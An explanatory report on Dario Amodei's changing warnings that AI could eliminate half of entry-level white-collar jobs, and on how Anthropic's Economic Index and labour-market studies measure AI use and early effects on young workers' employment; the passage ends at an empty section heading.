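# Anthropic's Economic Index and Dario Amodei's warnings about AI and jobs

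## What did Dario Amodei warn about jobs, and how has the warning changed?

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the AI model Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, oversaw research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on which tasks people use Claude for. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10-20%. He has repeated the warning many times since, and the versions differ more than readers would gather from the headlines.

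### Tasks, exposure and the unemployment rate

Economists who study AI and work usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A junior financial analyst, for example, gathers figures, builds spreadsheets, drafts reports, sits in on client meetings and fixes whatever goes wrong. The US Labor Department's O*NET database lists the tasks of each occupation, and an occupation's *exposure* is the share of those tasks that AI could do or speed up. A highly exposed job won't necessarily disappear. An analyst whose reports now take an hour instead of a day might become redundant or cover five times as many companies.

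In the Economic Index, *automation* means that a person hands Claude a task and adds little, and *augmentation* means that the person and Claude work on the task together. Elsewhere, "automation" normally means that AI does a task in place of a worker. When a programmer delegates an entire bug fix to Claude, that counts as automation in the Index, even though the programmer still has a job.

The unemployment rate is the number of people who have no job and are looking for one, divided by the number who are either working or looking. It leaves out people who give up the search, including graduates who cannot find a first job and enrol in a master's degree instead, so it may miss some of the loss of entry-level work that Amodei warned about.

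### The Axios interview

The argument began on 28 May 2025, when the American news site Axios published a *Behind the Curtain* column based on an interview with Amodei at his San Francisco office. Axios reported his warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10-20% in the next one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. The fields at risk were technology, finance, law and consulting.

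Axios also reported that Amodei and others feared companies would first stop opening new jobs, then stop refilling the ones people leave, and then replace their remaining workers with AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks on their own. If that order is right, the early damage would appear as weak hiring of young people, well before any wave of layoffs.

Anthropic's research at the time showed that people used AI mainly to augment their work. Amodei expected use inside companies to shift towards automation in "as little as a couple of years or less", or by about the middle of 2027. This is the easiest claim in the interview to check because the Economic Index measures something close to it.

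He also floated a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from people using their models would go to the government for redistribution. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models process and that companies bill for.) Axios wrote that such a tax could raise trillions of dollars. In a later essay, Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and the businesses built on top of them earning a total of about $3 trillion a year. A 3% levy on all of it would raise $90 billion a year, so raising $1 trillion would take about eleven years.

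### What the two numbers would mean

The forecast is hard to grade, even though it sounds precise. Axios paraphrased both headline numbers. The only directly quoted figure on joblessness comes from a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy booms and "20% of people don't have jobs". That is different from the unemployment rate and, taken literally, has long been true, because people without jobs include students and pensioners.

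Axios also did not define an entry-level white-collar job. The closest thing to a definition comes from a CNN interview from the same period, in a write-up carried by the broadcaster KRDO. Amodei listed the skills he had in mind: summarising a document, turning a bunch of sources into a report, and writing computer code. He said AI was "as good as a smart college student" at these. Because the list covers tasks rather than jobs, it can't be used to work out how many entry-level white-collar jobs there are, or how many half of them would be.

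The article has no derivation of the 10-20% either, but we can attempt one. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts unemployment at 4.2% in June 2026. If entry-level white-collar jobs made up 10% of all employment, a figure chosen purely for illustration, losing half of them would remove 5% of all jobs. If everyone affected kept looking and nobody found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 5 points, to roughly 9%. Even on those harsh assumptions, this is just below the bottom of Amodei's range.

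The same calculation can be done in reverse, starting with the unemployment rate and working out the number of entry-level jobs it would require. The table uses a rounded US labour force of 170 million and again assumes that nobody who loses a job finds another.

| Unemployment rate | People out of work | Share of all jobs that would have to be entry-level white-collar |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (June 2026) | about 7 million | – |
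| 10% | 17 million | about 12% |
| 20% | 34 million | about 33% |

On this basis, the 10% figure is at least conceivable, but the 20% figure would require a third of all American jobs to be both white-collar and entry-level. Otherwise, AI would also have to remove a great many senior or manual jobs, or the first losses would have to set off a recession. Amodei may well have had something like that in mind, since Axios reported that he expected losses across white-collar professions, "especially" at entry level. In that case, the second number is a much bolder claim that does not follow from the first.

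The definition of unemployment can also hide job losses, because it excludes people who aren't looking for work. If AI removed those same 5% of jobs and everyone affected stopped looking for work, the official rate would rise only from 4.2% to about 4.4%. Half of the entry-level jobs could therefore disappear with little change in the rate that Amodei chose to predict.

Amodei said only that AI "could" do this and gave no probability, so a healthy labour market in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong.

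### How the warning changed

In November 2025 Amodei appeared on *60 Minutes*. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports the same belief about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, now "within the next five years". It also mentions a spike in unemployment but doesn't say how large. His quoted words are milder than the paraphrase. He said that without intervention it was hard to imagine there would not be "some significant job impact", and he worried that the impact would be broader and faster than with earlier technology.

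Amodei made the full argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI. In it he tried to clear up what he saw as misunderstandings. Some critics had thought he was claiming that AI was already displacing jobs, and he agreed that it likely was not. Others had accused him of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. He answered by describing how labour markets normally adjust to new machines, using farming as the example. At first, better ploughs make farmers more productive. Then machines take over most of the job, and farmers do far more of what is left. Eventually machines do nearly everything, farm employment collapses, and people move to factories and later to offices.

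He would "bet pretty strongly" against AI going the same way, for four reasons:

- **Speed.** In two years AI models had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers, and people cannot retrain at that pace.
- **Breadth.** Entry-level work in finance, consulting and law calls for similar general abilities. A technology that hit only one of these fields would leave the other two as refuges, but AI hits all three. It would also be good at whatever new jobs the economy invented next, which is why he called it a "general labor substitute for humans".
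- **Ability.** AI seems to climb from the bottom of the skill ladder to the top across many kinds of work. The people it displaces may share a lower level of ability, which is harder to change than a profession, and he feared a jobless or very badly paid "underclass".
- **Gap-filling.** People usually keep the parts of a job that a machine does badly. AI companies look for exactly those weak spots and train the next model on them.

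Amodei conceded that speed alone would make the transition more painful but would not stop employment from eventually recovering. The case for lasting damage therefore depends mostly on breadth and gap-filling, or whether AI will leave people no tasks to move to. That is a prediction about future models, so today's unemployment figures cannot show whether it is right.

Amodei also responded to several objections. To the objection that businesses adopt new technology slowly, he replied that this was why his range ran to five years, and that start-ups would either help slower companies adopt AI or put them out of business. He thought physical work might be a refuge until AI speeds up robotics. He was less sure about jobs that need a human touch, but doubted that there were enough of them. Economists tend to prefer the objection based on comparative advantage, which holds that even if AI is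 better at everything, people can still earn a living at whatever they are least bad at. Amodei answered that if AI is thousands of times more productive, the small costs of dealing with a human could outweigh the gain, and that wages might be very low in any case. The point about wages is the stronger one, because comparative advantage guarantees that trade is worthwhile but not that people can live on what they earn from it.

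The wording had changed too. The January passage on jobs repeats the warning about half of entry-level white-collar jobs but omits the 10-20% unemployment figure. Axios had used "wipe out", but the passage says AI could "displace" these jobs and, a few paragraphs later, uses "disrupted", and a disrupted job may still exist. A footnote, however, uses "will" instead of "could". The passage also repeats the window of one to five years without a start date, so it is unclear whether the window still ends in May 2030 or now ends in January 2031.

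In May 2026 Amodei described AI's effect on jobs differently, but this was at most a change of emphasis. On stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that this 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper raises demand so much that people use more of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presented the remark as a change of narrative. But Amodei had already used the same 90% and 10% in his January essay to describe the middle stage of the farming story, and he was betting that AI would not stay in that stage. In New York he also added almost immediately that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies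 and could cause "this big disruption".

A month later, in June 2026, Amodei returned to a gloomier emphasis in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He saw "a decent possibility" that AI causes significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and wrote that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because it replicates human thinking so broadly. A footnote adds that the pace of AI may overwhelm the Jevons paradox. The essay's section on the economy gives no share of jobs, unemployment rate or deadline. Over thirteen months, the forecast lost its numbers but became more serious, moving from the predicted spike in unemployment that Axios had reported to the loss of work that might not come back.

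Anthropic as a company gave figures again in September 2026, when it outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market. Jassem (2026) covered them in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* for The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper.

The November 2026 headlines add little new information. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) drew on a post on X and a Fox News interview that was already months old. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) led with a phrase from Fox News too. Amodei had used it there long before, and the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* had quoted it by April.

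On December 7, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reported that he said the risk to jobs could limit how fast the United States rolls AI out. He opposed a pause by the American industry alone. He would back a halt to the development of the most advanced AI only if it were global and verifiable and included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. A Chinese wire report, 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), says he called such an agreement extremely unlikely but worth trying for. In January he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Slowing deployment is a smaller step than halting development, but he had not proposed it as an answer to job losses in either of his essays.

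### Is the warning hype?

Critics have said from the start that the warning serves Anthropic. Some say it works as advertising. Amodei gave the Axios interview after a day on stage promoting his models' abilities, and CBS News reported that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Telling those customers that AI can do the work of junior staff is close to a sales pitch. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, made a different argument, that the rules Amodei calls for would benefit Anthropic and other rich companies, which can afford to comply while smaller rivals cannot.

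Amodei told Axios that people who say "You're just hyping it up" should ask themselves, "what if they're right?" He has also pointed out that a token tax is not in his economic interest. On 60 Minutes he acknowledged that some of his predictions depend on the future and that "we're not always gonna be right". In June 2026 he denied wanting to be a "prophet of doom" and rejected the view, popular in his own industry, that AI merely needs "better marketing". He wrote that people worry because the risks are real.

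"What if they're right?" is a reason to prepare, but not evidence that they are right. The token tax is also weak evidence that Amodei is sincere, since suggesting a tax in an interview commits him to nothing. But the accusation of hype fits whatever he does. When he sounded more hopeful in May 2026, Lichtenberg suggested that either he had learned something new or the alarm had become politically expensive while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon. If alarm and reassurance are both good for business, the company's interests can't be used to judge which is true. The hype theory also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the US labour market.

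## How does the Economic Index measure AI use, and what has it found?

Anthropic is unusually well placed to check Amodei's prediction that companies would shift from augmentation to automation. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), only AI providers can directly see what people do with their tools. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios that society "needs information" about what AI is doing to the world, and that the Index was a way to contribute some.

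### How a conversation becomes a statistic

Suppose Maria asks Claude to plan a week's family holiday in Lisbon, with costs. She reads the plan, asks Claude to swap the museum day for a beach day, and then asks it to get the total below €2,000. The Index would turn this chat into a statistic using the method from its first study, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025).

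The researchers started with a sample of one million conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans during one week in December 2024. Claude, not anyone at Anthropic, reads Maria's chat for the study. It uses a system called Clio, introduced two months before the Index in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio first extracts a few attributes of each conversation, such as its language and topic. Maria's topic might be "planning a family holiday on a budget", without her name or her hotel.

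Clio then groups the conversations without a preset list of topics. It converts each short description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a standard clustering method groups descriptions whose numbers are close. Claude gives each group a title and sorts the groups into broader ones. When Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

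Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Claude leaves private details out of the first description, Clio discards groups with too few people or conversations, Claude leaves private details out of the group summaries, and a final check removes any group that still contains them. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups. They could not offer a mathematical guarantee because such guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions. *CLIOPATRA: Extracting Private Information from LLM Insights* (2026) is about attacks on systems of this kind, so it is best to read Anthropic's phrase "privacy-preserving" as a description of the design rather than a promise.

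The main Index figures use categories from O*NET instead. A small Claude model first decides whether a conversation might involve an occupational task. Maria's conversation passes because planning trips is part of a travel agent's job. O*NET contains nearly 20,000 tasks, too many for Claude to consider at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged them in a tree with 12 broad branches, 474 smaller ones and the individual tasks at the ends. Claude picks the best branch at each level. It might assign Maria's conversation to "Plan, describe, arrange, and sell itinerary tour packages", which counts towards travel agents. If several occupations shared the task, each would get an equal share of the conversation.

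Finally, Claude classifies the conversation as one of five patterns. Two count as automation. In a *directive* conversation, the person hands over a task with minimal interaction. In a *feedback loop*, the person mostly relays results, for example by pasting in error messages until the code works. The other three count as augmentation: *task iteration* (refining something together), *learning* (asking for an explanation) and *validation* (asking Claude to check the person's own work). Maria asked for two changes, so her conversation is task iteration. If she had copied the first plan into a document and made the same changes herself, the conversation would have been directive and counted as automation.

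To check the labels, Handa and colleagues read 150 conversations for each step, from chats that users had sent feedback on. They judged the O*NET task label acceptable in 86% of cases and the pattern label correct in 90.7%.

So Maria's holiday enters the data as augmented travel-agent work, although no travel agent took part. Non-work chats like hers are common. Even after screening, 23% of the conversations in the first study had nothing to do with work, and Anthropic (2025) dropped the screening in the second edition. In November 2025, 46% of chats were for work, 35% were personal and 19% were for coursework, according to Anthropic (2026). A travel agent may still have lost Maria as a customer, but the Index doesn't show whether she would ever have hired one.

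### What the first study found

Computer and mathematical occupations, mostly software work, made up 37.2% of Claude use but only about 4% of US employment. Arts and media came second with 10.3% of use. Relative to the workforce, occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree were the most over-represented. That fits the group Amodei worries about, but the Index can't isolate entry-level work because O*NET generally describes occupations, not seniority. For example, a first-year programmer and one with twenty years' experience share a task list.

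The most quoted result is that about 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. Only about 11% used it for at least half, and about 4% for at least three-quarters. Physical therapists, who just reached a quarter, used AI for research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment.

A task counted as using AI if it appeared in at least 15 of a million conversations, from at least five accounts, which is a low threshold. The 36% therefore measures how widely people had tried Claude, and is only weak evidence of how much of anyone's job it was doing. The figure had risen to 49% by January 2026, but it pools data from all editions of the index, so it cannot fall. Anthropic (2026) found that adding another million conversations from February barely changed it, which suggests that people were mostly using Claude for tasks already in the data.

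Handa and colleagues classified 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. Their sample covered only individuals' accounts and excluded business customers, including companies that buy Claude for their staff.

### How the Index has grown

In September 2025 Anthropic added data to the Index from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. By June 2026 Anthropic was also asking users what they expected to happen to their jobs. The June 2026 edition appears to be the latest, since the Index page was last updated on 26 June 2026.

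| Edition | Data | What was new | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 million chats from the 11 days after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 630 categories built from the chats themselves | Augmentation still 57% |
| September 2025 | Chats and API use, August 2025 | Countries, US states, business API use | Automation overtakes augmentation in chat |
| January 2026 | 1 million chats and 1 million API records, November 2025 | Five "primitives": task complexity, skills, purpose, autonomy, success | Augmentation leads again in chat; Claude succeeds less often on longer tasks |
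| March 2026 | 1 million chats and 1 million API records, February 2026 | Length of experience, choice of model | Experienced users succeed more often |
| June 2026 | Continuous samples, spring 2026 | Hourly patterns, outputs, a survey linked to usage | The heaviest delegators are the most optimistic |

The success measure matters most for jobs, because an employer can't hand Claude a task it keeps getting wrong. In November 2025, Claude rated its own work as successful in 67% of chats but only 49% of API records. The API rate was around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% for tasks that would take five hours or more. These figures predate Claude Opus 4.5, and models have improved a great deal since.

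Anthropic also used these rates to estimate how much of a worker's day Claude could handle. For some occupations, this gave a different result from counting tasks. Claude covered only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, entering data from source documents, takes up most of their time. Microbiologists looked safer because Claude could not do their laboratory work, though it covered half of their tasks.

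Another worry is that AI could take over the more skilled parts of a job. If Claude took over everything it already does in travel agents' work, they would lose planning itineraries but still print tickets and collect payments. Across the economy, the tasks in the Claude data needed about 14.4 years of education on average, compared with 13.2 for all tasks, so removing them would leave most jobs less skilled. Property managers are one exception, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep the negotiations.

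Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade. After accounting for AI's failures, it lowered the estimate to 1.2 points using the chat data and 1.0 using the API data. The estimates fell further, to 0.8 and 0.6, when Anthropic assumed that slow tasks limit the gains from faster ones. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still has to teach them.

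Some of the failures may be due to how people use Claude. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same task, and about 4 after further controls for things like country and model. People may get better at using Claude with practice. The gap could also exist because early adopters were more skilled to begin with, or because people who got poor results stopped using Claude.

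### Has use tipped towards automation?

Amodei's prediction for companies runs to about the middle of 2027. These are the shares in each edition so far:

| Data from | Automation in chat | Augmentation in chat | Automation in the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 43% (later given as 41%) | 57% (later given as 56%) | not measured |
| February – March 2025 | about 43% | 57% | not measured |
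| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | no figure in the main report | "increased slightly" | "decreased sharply" |
| Spring 2026 | no overall figure in the main report | no overall figure in the main report | no overall figure in the main report |

The two versions of the first row probably differ because the later one includes conversations that fit none of the five patterns.

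The prediction seemed to be coming true well ahead of schedule when directive chats rose from 27% to 39% of the total by August 2025, but their share fell back to 32% by November. Anthropic explained the rise by suggesting that AI was "rapidly winning users' confidence", and later attributed the fall to new features, such as file creation and memory, that may have encouraged people to work with Claude for longer. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic offered each one after the fact, so they don't help much in predicting the next change.

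The swings are also small enough that changes in method could explain part of them. Anthropic has repeatedly switched the Claude model that does the labelling, including between August and November 2025, when automation fell by 4 points. Anthropic says such switches tend to have modest effects, but even a modest effect could matter when the change is only 4 points. If about 9% of labels are wrong, as in the first study's check, a new model that makes different mistakes could account for a good part of the fall.

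Programmers were moving from the chat window to Claude Code, a tool that carries out programming tasks with less supervision, and much of that work shows up in the API data. Casual users were arriving at the same time, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of chats between November 2025 and February 2026. A falling automation share in chat could therefore mean that the most automated work has moved out of chat. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote about the January edition that work by AI agents would mostly count as automation, but the data did not track it separately.

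API use is closer to what Amodei was talking about, and it was mostly automation from the first measurement. Anthropic's full September report put automation at 77% of business uses. Amodei may have meant that companies would mostly automate, which was already true of API use within three months of the interview and may have been true before it. He may instead have meant that automation's share would rise, but the published figures suggest it fell.

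Even the API figures can mislead. Anthropic sees each API record as a single request and response, with no link to earlier ones, so an employee might correct every answer and the record could still look like a task handed over in one go. Claude Code causes the opposite problem, because it splits one job into many smaller requests that Anthropic counts separately. As Claude Code grew to a large share of the API sample, the mix of records changed, so February's sharp fall may not mean that businesses had become more hands-on. The chat samples cover only individual plans, so they miss employees who chat with Claude through a company account, who are the people the prediction was about.

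Better evidence for a shift comes from comparing products. In June 2026, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and found that it had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of task. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained when the same class of model did the work, so the product itself seems to encourage people to let go. If offices adopt such tools as programmers have, Amodei's prediction could still come true by mid-2027. (Autonomy isn't quite the same as automation. Translating a paragraph is fully handed over, but leaves Claude little to decide.)

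Experience alone doesn't seem to lead people to automate more. Long-time users hand over fewer whole tasks to Claude than new users do, and countries that use Claude more per person automate less. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that automated use might be a sign of sophisticated users, but in March 2026 it acknowledged that the data pointed the other way.

The kinds of work businesses are automating may matter more than the overall share. Office and administrative work, including sorting emails, processing invoices and scheduling meetings, rose by 3 percentage points to 13% of API records between August and November 2025. The share of sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, at least doubled in the three months to February 2026. Companies give much of this work to junior staff.

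None of these percentages measure job losses. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) presented the January edition as evidence that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs "instead of putting people out of work". But fewer than half of the chats were about work, and augmentation can also eliminate jobs if it lets one person do the work of two.

### What users expect to happen to their jobs

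The Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, asks users about this directly. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions from mid-May to early June, leaving out anyone with fewer than five sessions.

Only 10% thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job in the next 12 months. According to Anthropic, this is slightly below the rate at which Americans lose jobs in a normal year, although people in steady office work would usually expect to be safer than average. Of that 10%, 38% gave AI as a reason, or roughly 4% of the whole sample.

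They were much more pessimistic about junior colleagues. Over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job within a year above 60%. If taken literally, this is more alarming than Amodei's forecast, which allowed up to five years for half of entry-level office jobs to go. The answers are probably better read as a measure of mood, since people are often more pessimistic about others than about themselves. Still, early-career respondents were the most worried about job loss, and they said AI could do the largest share of their work.

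The people who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic. They were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, and to make their work feel more meaningful. Delegating may not have caused this optimism, because people who are already enthusiastic about AI may simply delegate more. Anthropic tried to account for this by controlling for how long each person had used Claude, and found the same pattern. That is a weak test, because people can sign up early out of curiosity or because their employer insists, and new users can be very enthusiastic.

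The two findings may not contradict each other. A manager who gives Claude the reports a junior analyst used to write has good reason to feel optimistic, even though the analyst has good reason not to. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, compared with 7% of US workers, and computer and mathematical workers made up about another 30%. Only 12% of the linked sample were women. The survey results describe committed Claude users, who have more to gain from AI than most people.

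### The limits of usage data

Every edition covers only Anthropic's customers. Claude is popular with programmers, and people who want to generate images or video have reason to use other products, so the same study of a rival's users could produce quite different shares. Outside researchers can't easily check this. Anthropic acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that analyses published by AI labs often address the labs' questions rather than those of outsiders. It ran a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic still collected the data.

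Claude also classifies its own conversations, and since January 2026 it has graded its own work. Anthropic checked the newer measures against human judgements on a small set of chats and described the measures as "directionally accurate", meaning good enough to tell higher from lower. The 67% success rate is therefore useful for comparing chat with the API, but it is not a reliable estimate of the share of tasks that a demanding employer would have accepted.

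A count of conversations doesn't measure hours of work, let alone jobs, because one chat might save a minute and another a week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* gives an example from November 2026 in which data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions but, by Anthropic's estimate, 27.6% of their time. The gap could easily be wider in jobs where people use Claude for one small part of the day.

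The Index's biggest gap is that it doesn't show what happens after a chat ends. Anthropic can see a report that Claude wrote, but not whether the user sent it to a client, rewrote it or threw it away, or whether the firm then hired one fewer graduate. Measuring effects on hiring requires employment data, which Anthropic has begun to compare with observed exposure, a measure built from the Index.

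## Have the predicted job losses appeared?

Job losses on the scale Amodei described have not appeared in US data. Unemployment is low, and it has not clearly risen in the occupations most exposed to AI. But fewer young people are getting jobs in those occupations, and economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

### How observed exposure works

To find out whether AI is eliminating jobs, researchers have to decide which jobs they expect it to affect. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published *Labor market impacts of AI*. It introduced a measure called *observed exposure*, which combines what AI could do in theory with the Economic Index's data on what people use Claude for.

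The theoretical part comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a language model could at least double the speed of each O*NET task. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered if it is feasible in theory and appears often enough in work-related Claude use. They give fully automated use full weight and augmentative use half weight, then average across the occupation's tasks, weighted by the working time each task takes.

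Suppose a letting agency's assistant has four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Feasible in theory? | Use of Claude at work | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine emails | 40% | Yes | Automated | 40 points |
| Writing property adverts | 20% | Yes | Augmentative | 10 points |
| Checking references | 10% | Yes | Too little to count | 0 |
| Showing people round flats | 30% | No | None | 0 |

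AI could speed up 70% of this job, but its observed exposure is 50%. If agencies handed the adverts over to Claude completely, observed exposure would rise to 60%, even if Claude had not improved. If they switched to ChatGPT for their emails, it would fall to 10%, because the measure only covers Claude.

Claude is often used for far fewer tasks than language models could in theory help with. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical share was 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had none. Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude authorise drug refills, for example, although the task is feasible in theory. Legal limits, specialised software and the need for a human check can slow adoption.

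### Has unemployment risen in exposed jobs?

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% who had no exposure, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Their method was difference-in-differences, which measures how the gap between two groups changes. If unemployment rose from 3% to 4% among exposed workers and stayed at 5% among the others, the gap would change by 1 point. The actual change since the release of ChatGPT was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

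AI may still have cost some people their jobs, because the test could detect only changes of about 1 percentage point or more. A quarter of the US labour force is roughly 42 million people, so AI could have put about 400,000 of them out of work without the test detecting it.

The two groups are also very different. Exposed workers earn 47% more on average and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. A bad year for restaurants could raise unemployment among cooks and hide a similar rise among programmers. The comparison would also miss a recession that hit both groups equally, which matters because Amodei's 20% figure is hard to reach without one.

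Very large losses would still be obvious. In one of the paper's examples, everyone in the most exposed tenth of workers loses their job and nobody finds another. These workers make up two-fifths of the most exposed quarter, so unemployment in that quarter rises by about 40 points, from 3% to 43%. Total unemployment rises from 4% to 13%, though the final figure should strictly be nearer 14%, because a tenth of the 96% who have jobs is 9.6%. Even losses this large would only put unemployment in the lower half of Amodei's 10-20% range.

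The test should also detect a white-collar version of the 2007-2009 recession, in which unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers would double from 3% to 6%, but nothing like that has happened.

For an October 2025 study, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracked the mix of occupations, reasoning that any major restructuring by AI would change how many people do each kind of work. They found no remarkable change. But this measure can't settle what is happening to entry-level work, because the mix would look the same if companies hired one experienced programmer in place of each junior one.

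### Are young people getting fewer jobs?

Massenkoff and McCrory also looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. In occupations with no exposure, the rate stayed at about 2% a month. In the most exposed occupations, the rate averaged 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. This result was only just statistically significant, and there was no such fall among workers over 25. According to TechInformed, the labels for the two groups are swapped in copies of the paper's chart from before 8 March, when Anthropic corrected them.

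The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The November 2025 version reports a 16% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it.

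The gap has since widened to 19%, according to the August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. On the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025, as 冷眸 (2026) reports in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

The 19% figure compares employment among these young people with employment among people of the same age in less exposed work, so it is not the share who have lost their jobs to AI. If both groups had started at 100 jobs and the less exposed group had grown to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89. The exposed group would have lost about 11 jobs, and the other 10 in the gap would be growth it missed.

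If the gap kept widening at the past year's pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. That would be serious, but well short of half, and it would apply only to the most exposed occupations. However, Amodei expects the pace to increase, so this linear projection is only weak evidence against his prediction.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reported that overall employment in the most exposed occupations fell by just 0.2% in the year to April 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 3.8%, while employment in the least exposed jobs grew by 2%. The pattern by age is somewhat uneven, since he also reported a 1.7% fall for people aged 31 to 34 and 2% growth for those aged 35 to 40.

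### Is AI the cause?

Google economists have blamed higher interest rates, which make expansion more expensive, because a company that stops expanding doesn't need many new graduates. Others have blamed technology companies for hiring too many people during the pandemic and then cutting back. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo has pointed to a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which companies keep their staff but recruit few people.

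Brynjolfsson and colleagues counter the overhiring theory by showing that the fall remains when they leave out technology firms or jobs that people can do remotely. A correction for pandemic hiring should also have faded by 2026, but the gap widened. Slok's explanation fits young people's difficulties in general, but it doesn't explain why their employment is growing in the least exposed jobs.

Interest rates are harder to rule out. The 16% estimate controls for shocks to each firm, so it shouldn't simply reflect a company cutting back on all its staff. But a company short of money might cut junior programmers before junior receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI, and this control would not remove that effect.

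The timing also weakens the case that AI is responsible. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year, so it can't have caused much of any fall that began earlier.

The August update added several caveats. The gap shrinks after controlling for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in some national surveys. The results depend more on the choice of statistical model after further controls for firms' overall hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as "early, descriptive indicators" rather than causal estimates.

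Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." The gap's persistence suggests that the first result wasn't a blip, but it doesn't establish the cause. AI probably explains some of the gap, particularly its recent growth, though nobody has shown how much.

Studies also disagree about wages. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used Economic Index data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay. Both employment results could be right, because an occupation can keep the same number of workers while employing fewer young ones, but the wage results are harder to reconcile.

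### How can hiring fall without raising unemployment?

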